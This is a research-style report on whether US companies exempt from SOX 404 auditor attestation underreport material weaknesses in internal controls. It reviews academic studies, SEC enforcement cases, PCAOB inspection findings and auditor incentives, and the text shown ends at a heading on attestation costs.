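The test of informativeness can detect underreporting if there is enough of it. Suppose that 10% of companies with a material weakness later restate, and 3% of companies without one. Of 100 exempt companies, 58 report effective controls. If all 58 are right, 3% of them will restate. If 29 of them actually have a weakness, 6.5% will restate, and disclosed weaknesses will predict restatements much less well. But if only five have an unreported weakness, the rate rises from 3% to 3.6%, which would be very difficult to detect in a study. The result is therefore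 evidence against widespread underreporting but compatible with the amount that Ge and colleagues estimated.

Several studies that the SEC cites also found that companies held down their public float to stay below the threshold and avoid attestation, although one found that this had almost stopped by 2010. If the companies with the most to hide tried hardest to stay exempt, exempt and non-exempt companies would differ in more than attestation. The companies in the study also varied fairly widely in size, with the largest having five times the float of the smallest.

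Research is also divided on whether attestation makes accounts more reliable. In its 2020 rule, the SEC cites a study by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson of companies with market values below $150 million, which found that those with attestation had more material misstatements from 2007 to 2013 than those without. The SEC thought this might reflect a temporary drop in the quality of control audits after 2007. It also cites several studies that found more reliable accounts at companies with attestation. One, by Schroeder and Shepardson, found that unaudited quarterly figures improved after companies began attestation, but not after they began management reports alone. The improvements were smaller after 2007.

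These results matter to investors, but they are only indirect evidence about underreporting, because a company like the oven maker can publish correct accounts while an important control is failing.

### What changed after companies became exempt

If attestation makes managers report honestly, their reports should change once they no longer need it. Chen, Didia and Li, in *Does management have incentives to disclose their internal control weaknesses*, counted the weaknesses that exempt companies disclosed from 2013 to 2017, just after Congress created the two exemptions. The number fell every year, from 1,685 to 1,293, while the number at companies that still needed attestation stayed roughly level. They concluded that managers had lost their incentive to disclose.

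The study by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence for underreporting, because most of the fall in disclosures came from a fall in the number of exempt companies filing reports. The proportion reporting a weakness only went from 37.5% to 34.9%. If it had not changed, the number of disclosures would still have dropped by about 290, three-quarters of the total decline. Better controls could explain the rest as easily as less honest reporting. Many of these companies had also never had attestation, so the exemption did not take an auditor's opinion away from them. The decline also did not last. Audit Analytics reports that 41.0% of companies filing only a management report had ineffective controls in fiscal 2020, and 38.4% in 2021.

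In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million, many of which had needed attestation until then. This made a much better test possible. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) compared companies below the new revenue limit with companies just above it in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, a working paper last revised in November 2024. They measured how much each group changed after 2020, so that events affecting both groups, such as the pandemic, would largely cancel out.

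The paper found no evidence that the newly exempt companies did worse. Their reported material weaknesses, misstatements and abnormal accounting adjustments did not increase relative to the other group. Few of the exempted companies chose to keep paying for control audits. The paper concludes that the change "did not significantly impair financial reporting quality".

The paper treats an increase in reported weaknesses as a sign that controls have become worse. That inference holds only if companies keep reporting as fully as before. Suppose that nine of 100 companies have ineffective controls and all nine report it. After the exemption, managers become less careful and 12 companies have ineffective controls, but three of them fail to notice or choose not to report it. The number of reports stays at nine, even though both controls and reporting have become worse.

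Misstatements are a partial check on whether exempt companies report fewer weaknesses than they have, because worse controls should eventually lead to more errors. But companies can take years to discover an error. The SEC left 2024 out of its restatement figures for this reason and warned that its 2023 figures were probably too low. A study finished in late 2024 could have missed many errors made in 2022 and 2023.

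The change also affected few companies. In 2020 the SEC expected it to free 295 companies from every attestation requirement. If Ge and colleagues are right that an audit would correct 3.5% of exempt companies' reports, only about ten of the 295 would have begun to underreport. The SEC also predicted that the rate of material restatements among these companies would rise by half a percentage point, or one or two companies a year. Changes this small could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary year-to-year variation.

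McCallen and colleagues can be more confident that nothing drastic happened. The SEC had also predicted that another 15% of the newly exempt companies, about 44 of the 295, would fail to maintain effective controls, and it expected the companies' own reports to show this. The SEC did expect the change to be gradual. But underreporting would have to be about four times as common as Ge and colleagues estimated to hide an increase of that size completely.

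### Weak companies and unreported weaknesses

Exempt companies report ineffective controls at least as often as audited ones. There is little support for the claim that most exempt companies with ineffective controls hide them. Kinney and Shepardson's results and both studies by McCallen and colleagues are evidence against it, and even Ge and colleagues' estimate implies that most of these companies report them.

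The evidence does support the smaller claim that some exempt companies, perhaps five to nine in every 100, report effective controls when they should not, and that an auditor would correct between two and four of them. These estimates come from one statistical model and data more than ten years old, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the higher rate of restatements after reports of effective controls also supports the claim, and the studies that found no difference could not reliably have detected an effect this small.

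All of these estimates count companies rather than weaknesses, and a company needs only one material weakness to report ineffective controls. If the oven maker reports that it has too few accountants, researchers count it as having reported correctly, even if its managers missed three other weaknesses.

This could explain why exempt companies report ineffective controls so often even though Bedard and Graham found that managers detected only about a quarter of the control deficiencies still open at year-end. Suppose managers have a 25% chance of finding each material weakness, independently of the others. A company with one weakness would report ineffective controls only 25% of the time. A company with eight would do so 90% of the time, because its managers would have to miss all eight to report effective controls. On average, they would still miss six of the eight.

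The real numbers are probably less extreme, since Bedard and Graham's figure is old and includes minor deficiencies. But the example shows that exempt companies could report quite reliably whether their controls work, yet list what is wrong with them much less reliably. Investors would learn that the oven maker has too few accountants, but not that it has stopped asking for acceptance forms. None of the studies of exempt companies tests for this.

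### How to settle the question

The studies disagree mainly because no one has examined the controls of exempt companies that reported them to be effective. Ge and colleagues infer unreported weaknesses from a model, and McCallen and colleagues look for the effects of such weaknesses in later reports and accounts. Another study of the same kind could include more companies, particularly if the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal to exempt another 1,596. But if companies' controls and their reporting both worsened, the number of reported weaknesses might again stay the same.

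The SEC or the PCAOB could answer the question directly by paying for control audits at a random sample of exempt companies. Managers would have to publish their conclusions before learning that an auditor was coming, since the prospect of an audit might make them more careful. The auditors would have to start soon afterwards, while they could still find out how the controls had worked at year-end.

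The auditors would find material weaknesses at 10 to 18 of 300 companies that had all reported effective controls, according to Ge and colleagues' estimate and depending on which reading of the 9.3% is correct. Finding none would make the estimate hard to defend, while finding 60 would mean that underreporting is much more common than any of these studies suggests. The experiment would cost about $63 million, based on the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year for attestation at one company.

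A second sample should consist of exempt companies that had already reported ineffective controls. Researchers could compare the weaknesses auditors found with those managers had listed to learn how complete the managers' lists were. This matters for the two-fifths of exempt companies that report ineffective controls.

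## Why an unchecked self-assessment leaves weaknesses out

An exempt company can leave a material weakness out of its report even if no one hid it. Managers have to find the weakness, classify it as material, and then disclose it, and they can fail at any step.

The share of material weaknesses that investors learn about is the product of the three success rates. As an invented example, suppose that managers with no attesting auditor find 60% of their companies' material weaknesses, grade 70% of those as material, and disclose 90% of those they grade as material. Investors then learn of about 38% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9). If the rates at companies with attestation are 85%, 90% and 98%, investors learn of about 75%. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 material weaknesses in each group.

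| What happens to 1,000 weaknesses (invented figures) | No attestation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers never find them | 400 | 150 |
| Managers find them but grade them too low | 180 | 85 |
| Managers grade them as material but withhold them | 42 | 15 |
| Managers report them | 378 | 750 |

Without attestation, 622 weaknesses are missing from the reports, but managers deliberately withhold only 42 of them. If every manager disclosed everything they considered material, the share of weaknesses reported would rise to just 42%. Honest managers can therefore underreport heavily, so underreporting alone does not prove concealment.

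It doesn't prove that managers are honest either. If managers found 90% of the weaknesses, graded 90% of those correctly and then disclosed only 47%, they would also report about 38%, while hiding more than half of what they knew. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two cases by reading the published reports, although the remedies are different. Harsher penalties for lying could help a lot in the second case. In the first case, they would add at most 42 reported weaknesses per 1,000, while raising the share that managers find from 60% to 85% would add about 158.

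The stages are also not fully separate. A manager who does not want to disclose a weakness can avoid an outright lie by grading it as less severe, or by not looking for it.

### Finding

Managers need skill, time and some distance from their own routines to find a weakness. An oven maker's controller who does not know that a sale depends on the bakery's acceptance will not see a problem with using shipping papers. If the company has only two accountants, they have to test the controls in the same weeks they close the books. If the department has used shipping papers every December for ten years, the staff may no longer think of the practice as an exception.

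Some companies disclosed control deficiencies before auditors had to examine their controls. *The discovery and reporting of internal control deficiencies prior to SOX-mandated audits* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney, 2007) compared these companies with others that disclosed none. The disclosing companies had more complex operations, more recent reorganizations, greater accounting risk, more auditor resignations and fewer resources for controls, all of which could make control failures more likely.

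Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues also looked for signs that managers had reasons to find and report problems. Companies that disclosed deficiencies had more past SEC enforcement actions and restatements, were more likely to use a dominant audit firm, and had more concentrated institutional ownership. Managers of such companies may look harder for problems because someone else might find them first. Many exempt companies are small and have few institutional investors, so their managers face less of this pressure.

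Leone (2007), in *Factors related to internal control disclosure*, accepted the evidence on risk but found the evidence on incentives less compelling, and offered alternative explanations. It is easy to think of one for restatements, since a company that has had to correct its accounts probably has worse controls than most and would have more to disclose even if its managers looked no harder. The comparison also counts companies that found no weaknesses and companies that found some but didn't report them as the same kind of non-discloser.

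Companies with fewer resources disclosed more weaknesses, which is also some evidence against the idea that small budgets keep weaknesses hidden. But a small budget can create weaknesses as well as make them harder to find. A company that finds three of its ten weaknesses will still disclose more than a company that finds its only weakness.

There is some evidence on familiarity, although it concerns auditors. *External auditor characteristics and internal control reporting under SOX section 302* found that, before control audits became mandatory, companies that had kept the same auditor for longer were less likely to disclose deficiencies. The comparison held constant whether a control weakness existed, so better controls should not explain the difference. Familiarity may have made the auditors less alert, and it could do the same to managers, who usually know the company even better. But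 the auditors may instead have noticed the problems and been reluctant to press a client they wanted to keep.

Companies with more money and expertise can still miss weaknesses. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls in their first reviews* compares 344 companies that reported material weaknesses for 2004 in their original reports with 56 that reported them only after amending their reports. Larger companies and clients of the Big Four accounting firms were more likely to have to amend. Large companies may have more places for a weakness to go unnoticed, and their mistakes may also attract more attention.

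Some managers do not complete the required assessment. In January 2019 the SEC announced settlements with the steelmaker Grupo Simec and the dairy company Lifeway Foods, whose managers had failed to complete it two years in a row (SEC, 2019). Both companies were already reporting material weaknesses, so their managers may have thought they knew what the assessment would find.

### Grading

At the oven maker, the grade for the missing acceptance forms depends on whether the chief financial officer's monthly review would have caught the error. If the chief financial officer does the grading, calling the failure material means admitting that the review is not good enough. People generally like to think their work is sound, so the chief financial officer could sincerely overrate the review.

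Bedard and Graham found that managers graded deficiencies as less severe than auditors did, which fits this explanation. SEC staff have also repeatedly complained about grading. PLI, which trains lawyers and accountants, reports that the staff see too many companies identify a deficiency and then misjudge whether it is a material weakness.

The staff's concern led to a case against Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil company that grew so quickly in 2010 and 2011 that its accountants could not finish their monthly closing on time. According to the SEC (2016), the chief financial officer and the chief accounting officer knew about the strain but concluded that the company had no material weakness. An outside consultant who tested the controls found "inadequate and inappropriately aligned staffing" and thought the potential for error was a substantial risk, but also rated the problem as less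 than a material weakness.

The partner who led the outside audit then made the same choice, even though the partner had recognized that the staffing problem "increases the possibility of a material error occurring and being undetected", which is very close to the definition of a material weakness. The SEC faulted both the conclusion and the failure to document the reasons for it.

The company agreed to a $250,000 penalty, subject to approval by a bankruptcy court. The former chief financial officer agreed to pay $25,000 and the consultant $15,000. The chief accounting officer and the audit partner accepted suspensions from practicing before the SEC and could apply for reinstatement after a year. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

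At Magnum Hunter everyone apparently saw the same facts, so the weakness was missed when they graded its severity. Pride in one's own work can't fully explain this, because neither the consultant nor the audit partner had run the accounting department. Management's view may have influenced them, as it did the auditors in Earley and colleagues' experiment, or they may have wanted to keep a client. The test may also be vague enough that four experienced people can all misapply it.

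Managers who grade a weakness as less severe than the auditor does may be right, because they may know of another control that would have caught the error. If the weakness never leads to a misstatement, there may be no way to tell which grade was right. The 70% in the example is therefore harder to estimate than the other two rates.

### Disclosing

Managers who have found a weakness and classified it as material know that a report of effective controls would be false. They might still publish one to protect the share price, their pay and jobs, or their position in a later lawsuit.

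A company's share price matters most when it is about to raise money. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found that companies with greater need for outside capital were less likely to report weaknesses that later restatements showed they had. Hermanson and Ye found fewer early warnings of weaknesses at companies that went on to sell shares. Both results are consistent with companies hiding weaknesses, but a company busy raising money and expanding may also have less time to look for them.

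Investors seem to care about weaknesses. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* found that companies whose restatements were linked to a disclosed weakness had worse share returns and more class action lawsuits than other restating companies. Option prices also implied that investors expected larger swings in these companies' share prices. A weakness may lead investors to doubt the rest of the accounts. But these companies may also have made worse errors, and a price fall after a restatement does not show how far the price would fall if a company disclosed only a weakness.

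Executives who own shares or receive bonuses tied to the share price lose money when it falls. This gives them a reason to keep quiet about a weakness, but also a reason to fix it before the end of the year. Their choice probably depends on how much the fix costs. The oven maker can start using acceptance forms again for almost nothing, while hiring another accountant adds a salary every year.

The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the Section 404 threshold that had restated their accounts, and found that the exempt ones were more likely to replace their chief executive. They found no such difference for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the accounts, and concluded that replacing the chief executive was largely symbolic. The chief executive of an exempt company may therefore have more to lose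 if the accounts are wrong. This is a good reason to fix weaknesses, but it could also make admitting them in writing seem dangerous.

### What happens to companies that admit a weakness

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that when a company restated its accounts, its managers were worse off if they had warned investors that the controls were weak. They studied 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal, reports in a press release on the study, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, that 134 of these companies had disclosed material weaknesses before restating and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 acknowledged a weakness when they restated.

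Rice and colleagues compared four consequences, controlling for the size of the misstatement, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted to the restatement. Companies that had disclosed weaknesses in advance fared no better on any of them, and usually fared worse:

| Consequence | How much more likely after an advance disclosure |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
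| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

One proposed explanation is that an earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim they did not know about the problem. The disclosure may also help the SEC pick cases it can win. The pattern was the same among companies with evidence that the misstatement was intentional.

This study is the best evidence that managers have something to gain by keeping quiet, but it has a serious limitation because every company in its sample restated. It leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct their accounts. Suppose that managers who keep quiet about a weakness have a 10% chance of a restatement and a 40% chance of losing their jobs if one happens, which makes their overall risk 4%. If disclosing the weakness leads to repairs that cut the chance of a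 restatement to 5%, but raises the chance of losing their jobs after one to 60%, their overall risk falls to 3%. In this invented example, managers are safer if they disclose, even though they are more likely to lose their jobs if a restatement happens.

The companies may also have differed in ways that the statistical controls did not capture. Those that gave advance warning may have had more serious weaknesses, which would make harsher treatment reasonable. Of the 525 that gave no warning, 211 did not acknowledge a weakness even when they restated. Some of them may have had effective internal controls and been unlucky. Including them in the comparison would make silence look safer than it is for managers who know about a weakness.

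### What the SEC has punished

Managers at QSGI, a Florida company that resold used computer equipment, clearly knew about a problem with its controls and did not disclose it. Staff at its Minnesota warehouse took parts out of machines without recording it, so the accounts still listed the machines as complete. The company introduced new controls in February 2008, but staff widely ignored them. In the last days of 2008, senior managers, including the chief executive, Marc Sherman, discussed the failure and agreed that fixing the controls would have to wait until 2009.

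The managers did not tell the auditors about the problems. The company's management report stated that Sherman had taken part in assessing the controls under a named framework. In its final order, *In the Matter of Marc Sherman* (2015), the SEC found that he had taken no part in the assessment and was unfamiliar with the framework. It also found that the auditors would have changed their procedures if they had known about the problems. An ordinary audit of the accounts is therefore a weaker safeguard at exempt companies if managers mislead the auditor.

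In its July 2014 charges, the SEC (2014) also alleged that Sherman and the former chief financial officer had recorded inventory and customer debts up to a week early so that QSGI could borrow more from its main lender. The final order against Sherman does not include this allegation. Sherman paid $7,500 and the former chief financial officer $23,000, and each accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Neither admitted or denied the findings. QSGI had filed for bankruptcy five years before the charges.

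The false statement that the SEC identified in QSGI's management report was about who had done the assessment. That kind of falsehood is much easier to prove than an unreasonable grading of a deficiency, and it could be harder still to prove that managers should have found a weakness they missed. Enforcement is therefore best suited to the disclosure stage, where the fewest weaknesses are lost in the invented example.

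The SEC also rarely brings cases about controls alone. Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Targets Ineffective Controls* counted 930 accounting and auditing enforcement releases that cited internal control problems between 1999 and January 2019. Of these, 723 (78%) had a related restatement, and only 37 had summaries that used the term "material weakness". The median penalty was $100,000. A manager who hides a weakness that never leads to an accounting error has little reason to expect SEC enforcement.

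Managers may now have even less reason to report weaknesses, because SEC enforcement has fallen. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* reports that the SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, 68% fewer than in 2024 and a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026) reports that actions of all kinds against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026. However, the SEC recently set up a unit for financial reporting and accounting misconduct, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) interprets as a sign that the SEC will put more resources into such cases.

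Companies that honestly disclose their weaknesses can also get into trouble. The 2019 settlements covered four companies that had disclosed material weaknesses for between seven and ten years without fixing them:

| Company | Years of disclosed weaknesses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 | $200,000 |
| Lifeway Foods | 9, plus a combination of lesser deficiencies in a tenth | $100,000 |
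| Digital Turbine | 7 | $100,000 |
| CytoDyn | 9 | $35,000 |

An SEC official said at the time that companies "cannot hide behind disclosures". The law requires companies to maintain adequate controls as well as to report on them, and the SEC was enforcing the duty to maintain them. Audit Analytics notes that only Lifeway had restatements related to the weaknesses in the SEC's announcement. The cases might persuade some companies to fix their controls, but a cynical manager could conclude that it is safer not to disclose weaknesses in the first place.

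### Why managers admit weaknesses anyway

Managers who know about a material weakness and report effective controls risk a fraud charge, and emails like those QSGI's managers sent can prove what they knew. Disclosing the weakness removes that risk. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure also makes it harder for managers to plead ignorance later, so it protects them best when other people could prove what they knew. If the payroll accountant has written a memo about the missing acceptance forms, the oven maker's managers would be foolish to leave them out of their assessment. The temptation to leave them out is greater if only the chief financial officer knows.

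Some small companies routinely admit weaknesses in their internal controls. In *Repeat adverse ICFR assessments*, Keohane (2023) counted 4,892 companies that reported ineffective controls in at least two consecutive years between 2004 and 2022. Most (3,636) had one to four such repeats, but 81 had 13 to 16. In 2022, 77% of the repeat reports cited a need for better-trained accounting staff, and 69% cited too little separation of duties. CytoDyn published almost the same description of its weaknesses for nine consecutive years.

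An admission like this probably does little harm to a very small company. Its investors already know it has two accountants, so the news should hardly affect the share price, and hiring a third might cost more than it is worth to the company. But larger companies can have long records too, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which had 16 repeats.

Companies exempt from auditor attestation often report ineffective controls, even though managers have reasons to keep quiet, partly because they admit to routine weaknesses such as having too few accountants. Admitting that the chief financial officer told staff to ignore customer acceptance forms is much harder. Once management has decided to report ineffective controls because of the staff shortage, discovering that forms are missing would not change its conclusion, so it has less reason to check.

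## What audited reports miss

Most studies of exempt companies compare them with companies that have auditor attestation. If audited companies also fail to report many of their weaknesses, a small difference between the two groups could mean that both leave many out.

Rice and Weber studied audited companies that had restated their accounts and had control weaknesses at the time of the original errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in the control reports published with the original accounts. At the rest, management and the auditor had both called the controls effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

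Companies were more likely to have reported the weakness if they were in poor financial health, had a history of accounting or control problems, or had recently changed their auditor or managers. Reporting was also more likely when the auditor put in more effort. It was less likely at larger companies and at those that needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. Some of these results have innocent explanations. An auditor who knows that a company had problems last year will probably look harder, and a new chief financial officer can easily admit to a weakness that a predecessor left behind.

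### Why the true share could be higher or lower

Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. Companies that report a weakness may restate less often, because they can fix it. Suppose that 60 of 100 audited companies with a material weakness report it and 40 do not. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second later restate, nine companies restate, and only three had reported a weakness. A researcher who looked only at the restating companies would find a reporting rate of 33%, when the true rate was 60%.

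The one-third figure could also be too high. DeFond and Lennox's 2015 working paper, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (published in a journal in 2017), found much lower rates. Among clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) whose accounts later proved materially wrong, 19.9% had received an adverse opinion on their controls in 2005, and 3.8% in 2010. DeFond and Lennox suspect that Rice and Weber's figure is higher partly because it excludes companies that restated without admitting to a control weakness.

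In Rice and colleagues' later sample of 659 restating companies, the American Accounting Association's figures imply that 20% had given a warning, or 30% if companies that never acknowledged a weakness are excluded. DeFond and Lennox's percentages are probably too low, because they assume that every material misstatement proves a material weakness. That assumption is too strict, since effective controls provide only reasonable assurance.

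### Naming a weakness after the error

A restatement is an indicator of a material weakness, so after one occurs, an auditor has a strong reason to conclude that the controls had failed. Before anyone knew about the error, the auditor could judge only from the controls themselves.

Suppose the oven maker's auditor checks 25 sales for acceptance forms, finds one form missing and treats it as an isolated mistake. A year later, the company discovers that it recorded five January sales in December, and the auditor now calls the missing form a sign of a material weakness. Rice and Weber would count this as a weakness that the company and its auditor failed to report, although another careful auditor might also have treated the missing form as an isolated mistake, given the same evidence.

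The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes a case with the same sequence. A client of the firm restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection and then revised its report on its controls. The firm revised its opinion to include a material weakness. The sequence alone does not show whether the firm could have found the weakness earlier.

Investors got no warning either way, but better auditing could have prevented only some of these misses. The two-thirds figure in Rice and Weber's study therefore does not measure how often auditors do poor work.

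### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors can judge an audit without waiting for a restatement. They review parts of selected audits and consider whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. If it did not, the audit appears in Part I.A of the firm's public inspection report. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that appear there. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

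| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Many of these deficiencies are in the audit of controls. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports problems with the work on controls in seven of the eight deficient audits. Inspectors reviewed 56 KPMG audits that covered controls, so they found problems with that work in one in eight.

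One KPMG client held assets for its customers and stored the passwords to those assets on mobile devices. The auditor did not test any controls against loss or misuse of the devices. Another client, a lender, had its own staff review the risk ratings of its commercial loans every year. The auditor tested this control but did not consider that the staff had not finished that year's review.

Neither finding proves that the client's controls were ineffective. Inspectors can conclude that the auditor did not have enough evidence to rule out a material weakness, but often not whether there was one. They have the auditor's files and the company's public filings, but no direct access to its managers or books. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), audit firms often respond by doing more work, which may confirm the original opinion or uncover a weakness they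 had missed.

The 2023 inspections of EY, PwC and KPMG found 47 deficient audits. In three of them, two at EY and one at PwC, the auditor changed its opinion on the controls to adverse. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) also describes two audits from the 2024 inspection in which the client and the firm revised their control reports to include additional material weaknesses. So an audited report that discloses some material weaknesses can still omit others. These numbers are small, but they may be too low, because the firm that gave the original opinion usually does the extra work and has little incentive to find that it was wrong.

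Deficiency rates probably overstate how often a typical audit falls short, because inspectors mostly choose risky audits. At each Big Four firm in 2025, they chose 48 audits for their risk, 12 at random and 4 to examine special topics. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and its reports on the other three firms show that 19 of the 20 deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. But inspectors review only parts of each audit, so they may miss deficiencies in the rest.

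Exempt companies mostly use smaller audit firms, which do much worse in inspections. In 2024, the PCAOB staff estimated that 61% of the audits inspected at firms with no global network and 100 or fewer public clients lacked enough evidence. These firms rarely audit controls, and their audits of the accounts are the main outside check on many exempt companies.

### Whether audits improved or inspectors softened

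EY attributes its 5% rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) points out that there was only one restatement across the 312 audits inspected at the six firms.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), is more sceptical. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in 2025, whereas the earlier trend would have put it between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four inspection reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but says this is speculation because the process is confidential.

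Some of the improvement is probably real. Rates had already fallen at all six firms in the 2024 inspections, which the PCAOB published under its previous leadership. The Big Four's rate was also fairly low in 2020, at 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. But no one outside the process can tell how much of the latest fall reflects better audits.

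### Whether inspections make auditors report more

Deficiency rates can also rise because inspectors look harder. In 2009, an SEC official suggested that auditors might be missing material weaknesses, because the number of companies reporting them kept falling. The PCAOB told its inspectors to start concentrating on control audits in 2010. The share of inspected Big Four audits with deficient control work then rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 32.7% in 2013.

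DeFond and Lennox studied how auditors responded to inspection findings, using 13,933 opinions on controls for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each audit firm, they compared the deficiency rate for control audits in one inspection report with how often the firm then gave adverse opinions before the next report. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

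Audit firms that inspectors had criticized more went on to give more adverse opinions on internal control. The predicted share of clients with an adverse opinion was 2.0% after an inspection report with few deficiencies in internal control audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with many (the 90th).

Clients with misstated accounts became more likely to receive adverse opinions on their controls, so DeFond and Lennox argue that auditors were doing better work and not just failing more clients to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. This is good evidence that inspections helped, but auditors still missed most cases. In 2013, the Big Four gave adverse opinions to only 9.0% of clients whose accounts were materially wrong, up from 3.8% in 2010.

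Inspectors faulted auditors for inadequate testing of controls in 17% of the audits they reviewed, and for poorly judging the severity of a weakness they had found in only 2%. Both kinds of criticism led to more adverse opinions. The 2% may make severity grading look better than it is, since auditors can underrate only the deficiencies they find. Inspectors also judged whether auditors had enough evidence for their grades, and no inspection report criticized a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion.

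PCAOB staff describe one grading failure that could have happened at the oven maker. A control over sales orders and prices had failed, and the auditor accepted other controls as a backup without noticing that they did not cover all the same risks.

### Who pays the auditor

The audit committee hires the auditor, but the company pays the fee and can change firms. DeFond and Lennox cite research suggesting that auditors who give adverse opinions on controls are more likely to lose the client. An auditor who is unsure how to grade a deficiency therefore has a financial reason to grade it as less severe.

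Rice and Weber's finding on payments for other services fits this explanation. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* reports a result from the first year of Section 404 that also fits: companies that reported weaknesses only after amending their reports had paid their auditors a larger share of total fees for non-audit work. But companies that buy a lot of advice may also have more complicated controls. The conflict of interest does not explain why clients of the largest audit firms reported weaknesses less often, because those firms depend least on any one client. Rice and Weber treat that result with particular caution because auditors also influence which errors lead to restatements.

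Independence rules restrict auditors' investments in their clients and the other services they can sell them, but an auditor can follow all of these rules and still want to keep the client's fee. KPMG reported 19 possible breaches involving 17 clients over 12 months. Seven of the possible breaches were investments in clients, and KPMG concluded that none of the 19 had impaired its objectivity.

Bad inspection results can hurt auditors' pay and chances of promotion, but they seem to matter less to clients. DeFond and Lennox cite research which found that US audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavorable inspection reports, and auditors said in interviews that clients took little interest in the details. Reputation can still matter greatly after a public disaster, as it did for Arthur Andersen, which audited both Enron and WorldCom and collapsed in 2002.

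Shareholders can sue an auditor, and the PCAOB can fine it or bar it from auditing public companies. The threat of a lawsuit is strongest when the accounts are wrong and investors have lost money, so an auditor has little to fear from shareholders if a weakness it missed never causes an error. The threat of discipline has also weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million.

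### Audit firms' checks on themselves

Audit firms also inspect their own work. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit teams can often predict which audits their firm will inspect, and work harder on those. Teams return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but work harder on the client's later audits after a bad one. This extra work makes the client's accounts more reliable only if the PCAOB has not found the firm's inspection program deficient.

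The PCAOB reviews these internal systems, known as quality control, but by law it must keep its criticisms private for 12 months and can publish them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. In 2024 it assessed firms' fixes for 101 inspection reports, and in about a third of them the firm had left at least one problem unresolved. A company choosing an auditor may therefore learn about a serious flaw in the firm's quality control a year late, or not at all if the firm fixed it in time.

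A stricter quality control standard, QC 1000, was originally due to take effect in December 2025. The PCAOB loosened it in 2026, and the SEC approved the changes in November. The PCAOB is also considering inspections that take more account of firms' quality control, according to materials published in August (PCAOB, 2026). This could help inspectors find the riskiest audits. But if they inspect less where a firm's own systems look good, they will depend more on the firm's checks on itself, just as the standard for those checks becomes looser. Neither change has had time to affect inspection results.

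### What this means for comparisons with exempt companies

Suppose managers would report 40 of every 100 material weaknesses without an auditor. If auditors find half of the other 60 and make sure companies report them, audited companies report 70. If auditors find only a tenth of the 60, audited companies report 46. The gap between audited and exempt companies shrinks from 30 to 6, although exempt companies leave out 60 weaknesses in both cases.

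Studies that find little difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect weak control audits. The threshold study by McCallen and colleagues covers 2004 to 2015, including the years when adverse opinions became much rarer even among companies with misstated accounts. The law required attestation throughout, but auditors reported more weaknesses after inspectors began checking their control work closely. Attestation therefore adds more to management's own report when inspectors check the auditors well.

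## Why smaller companies were exempted, and the 2026 proposal to exempt most companies

Congress and the SEC have repeatedly decided that attestation costs some companies more than it is worth. They have relied on four claims: an audit of controls has large fixed costs, these costs weigh more heavily on small companies, investors in small companies gain less from the audit, and the burden discourages companies from going or staying public. The evidence is fairly good for the first two claims and much weaker for the other two.

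### What attestation costs

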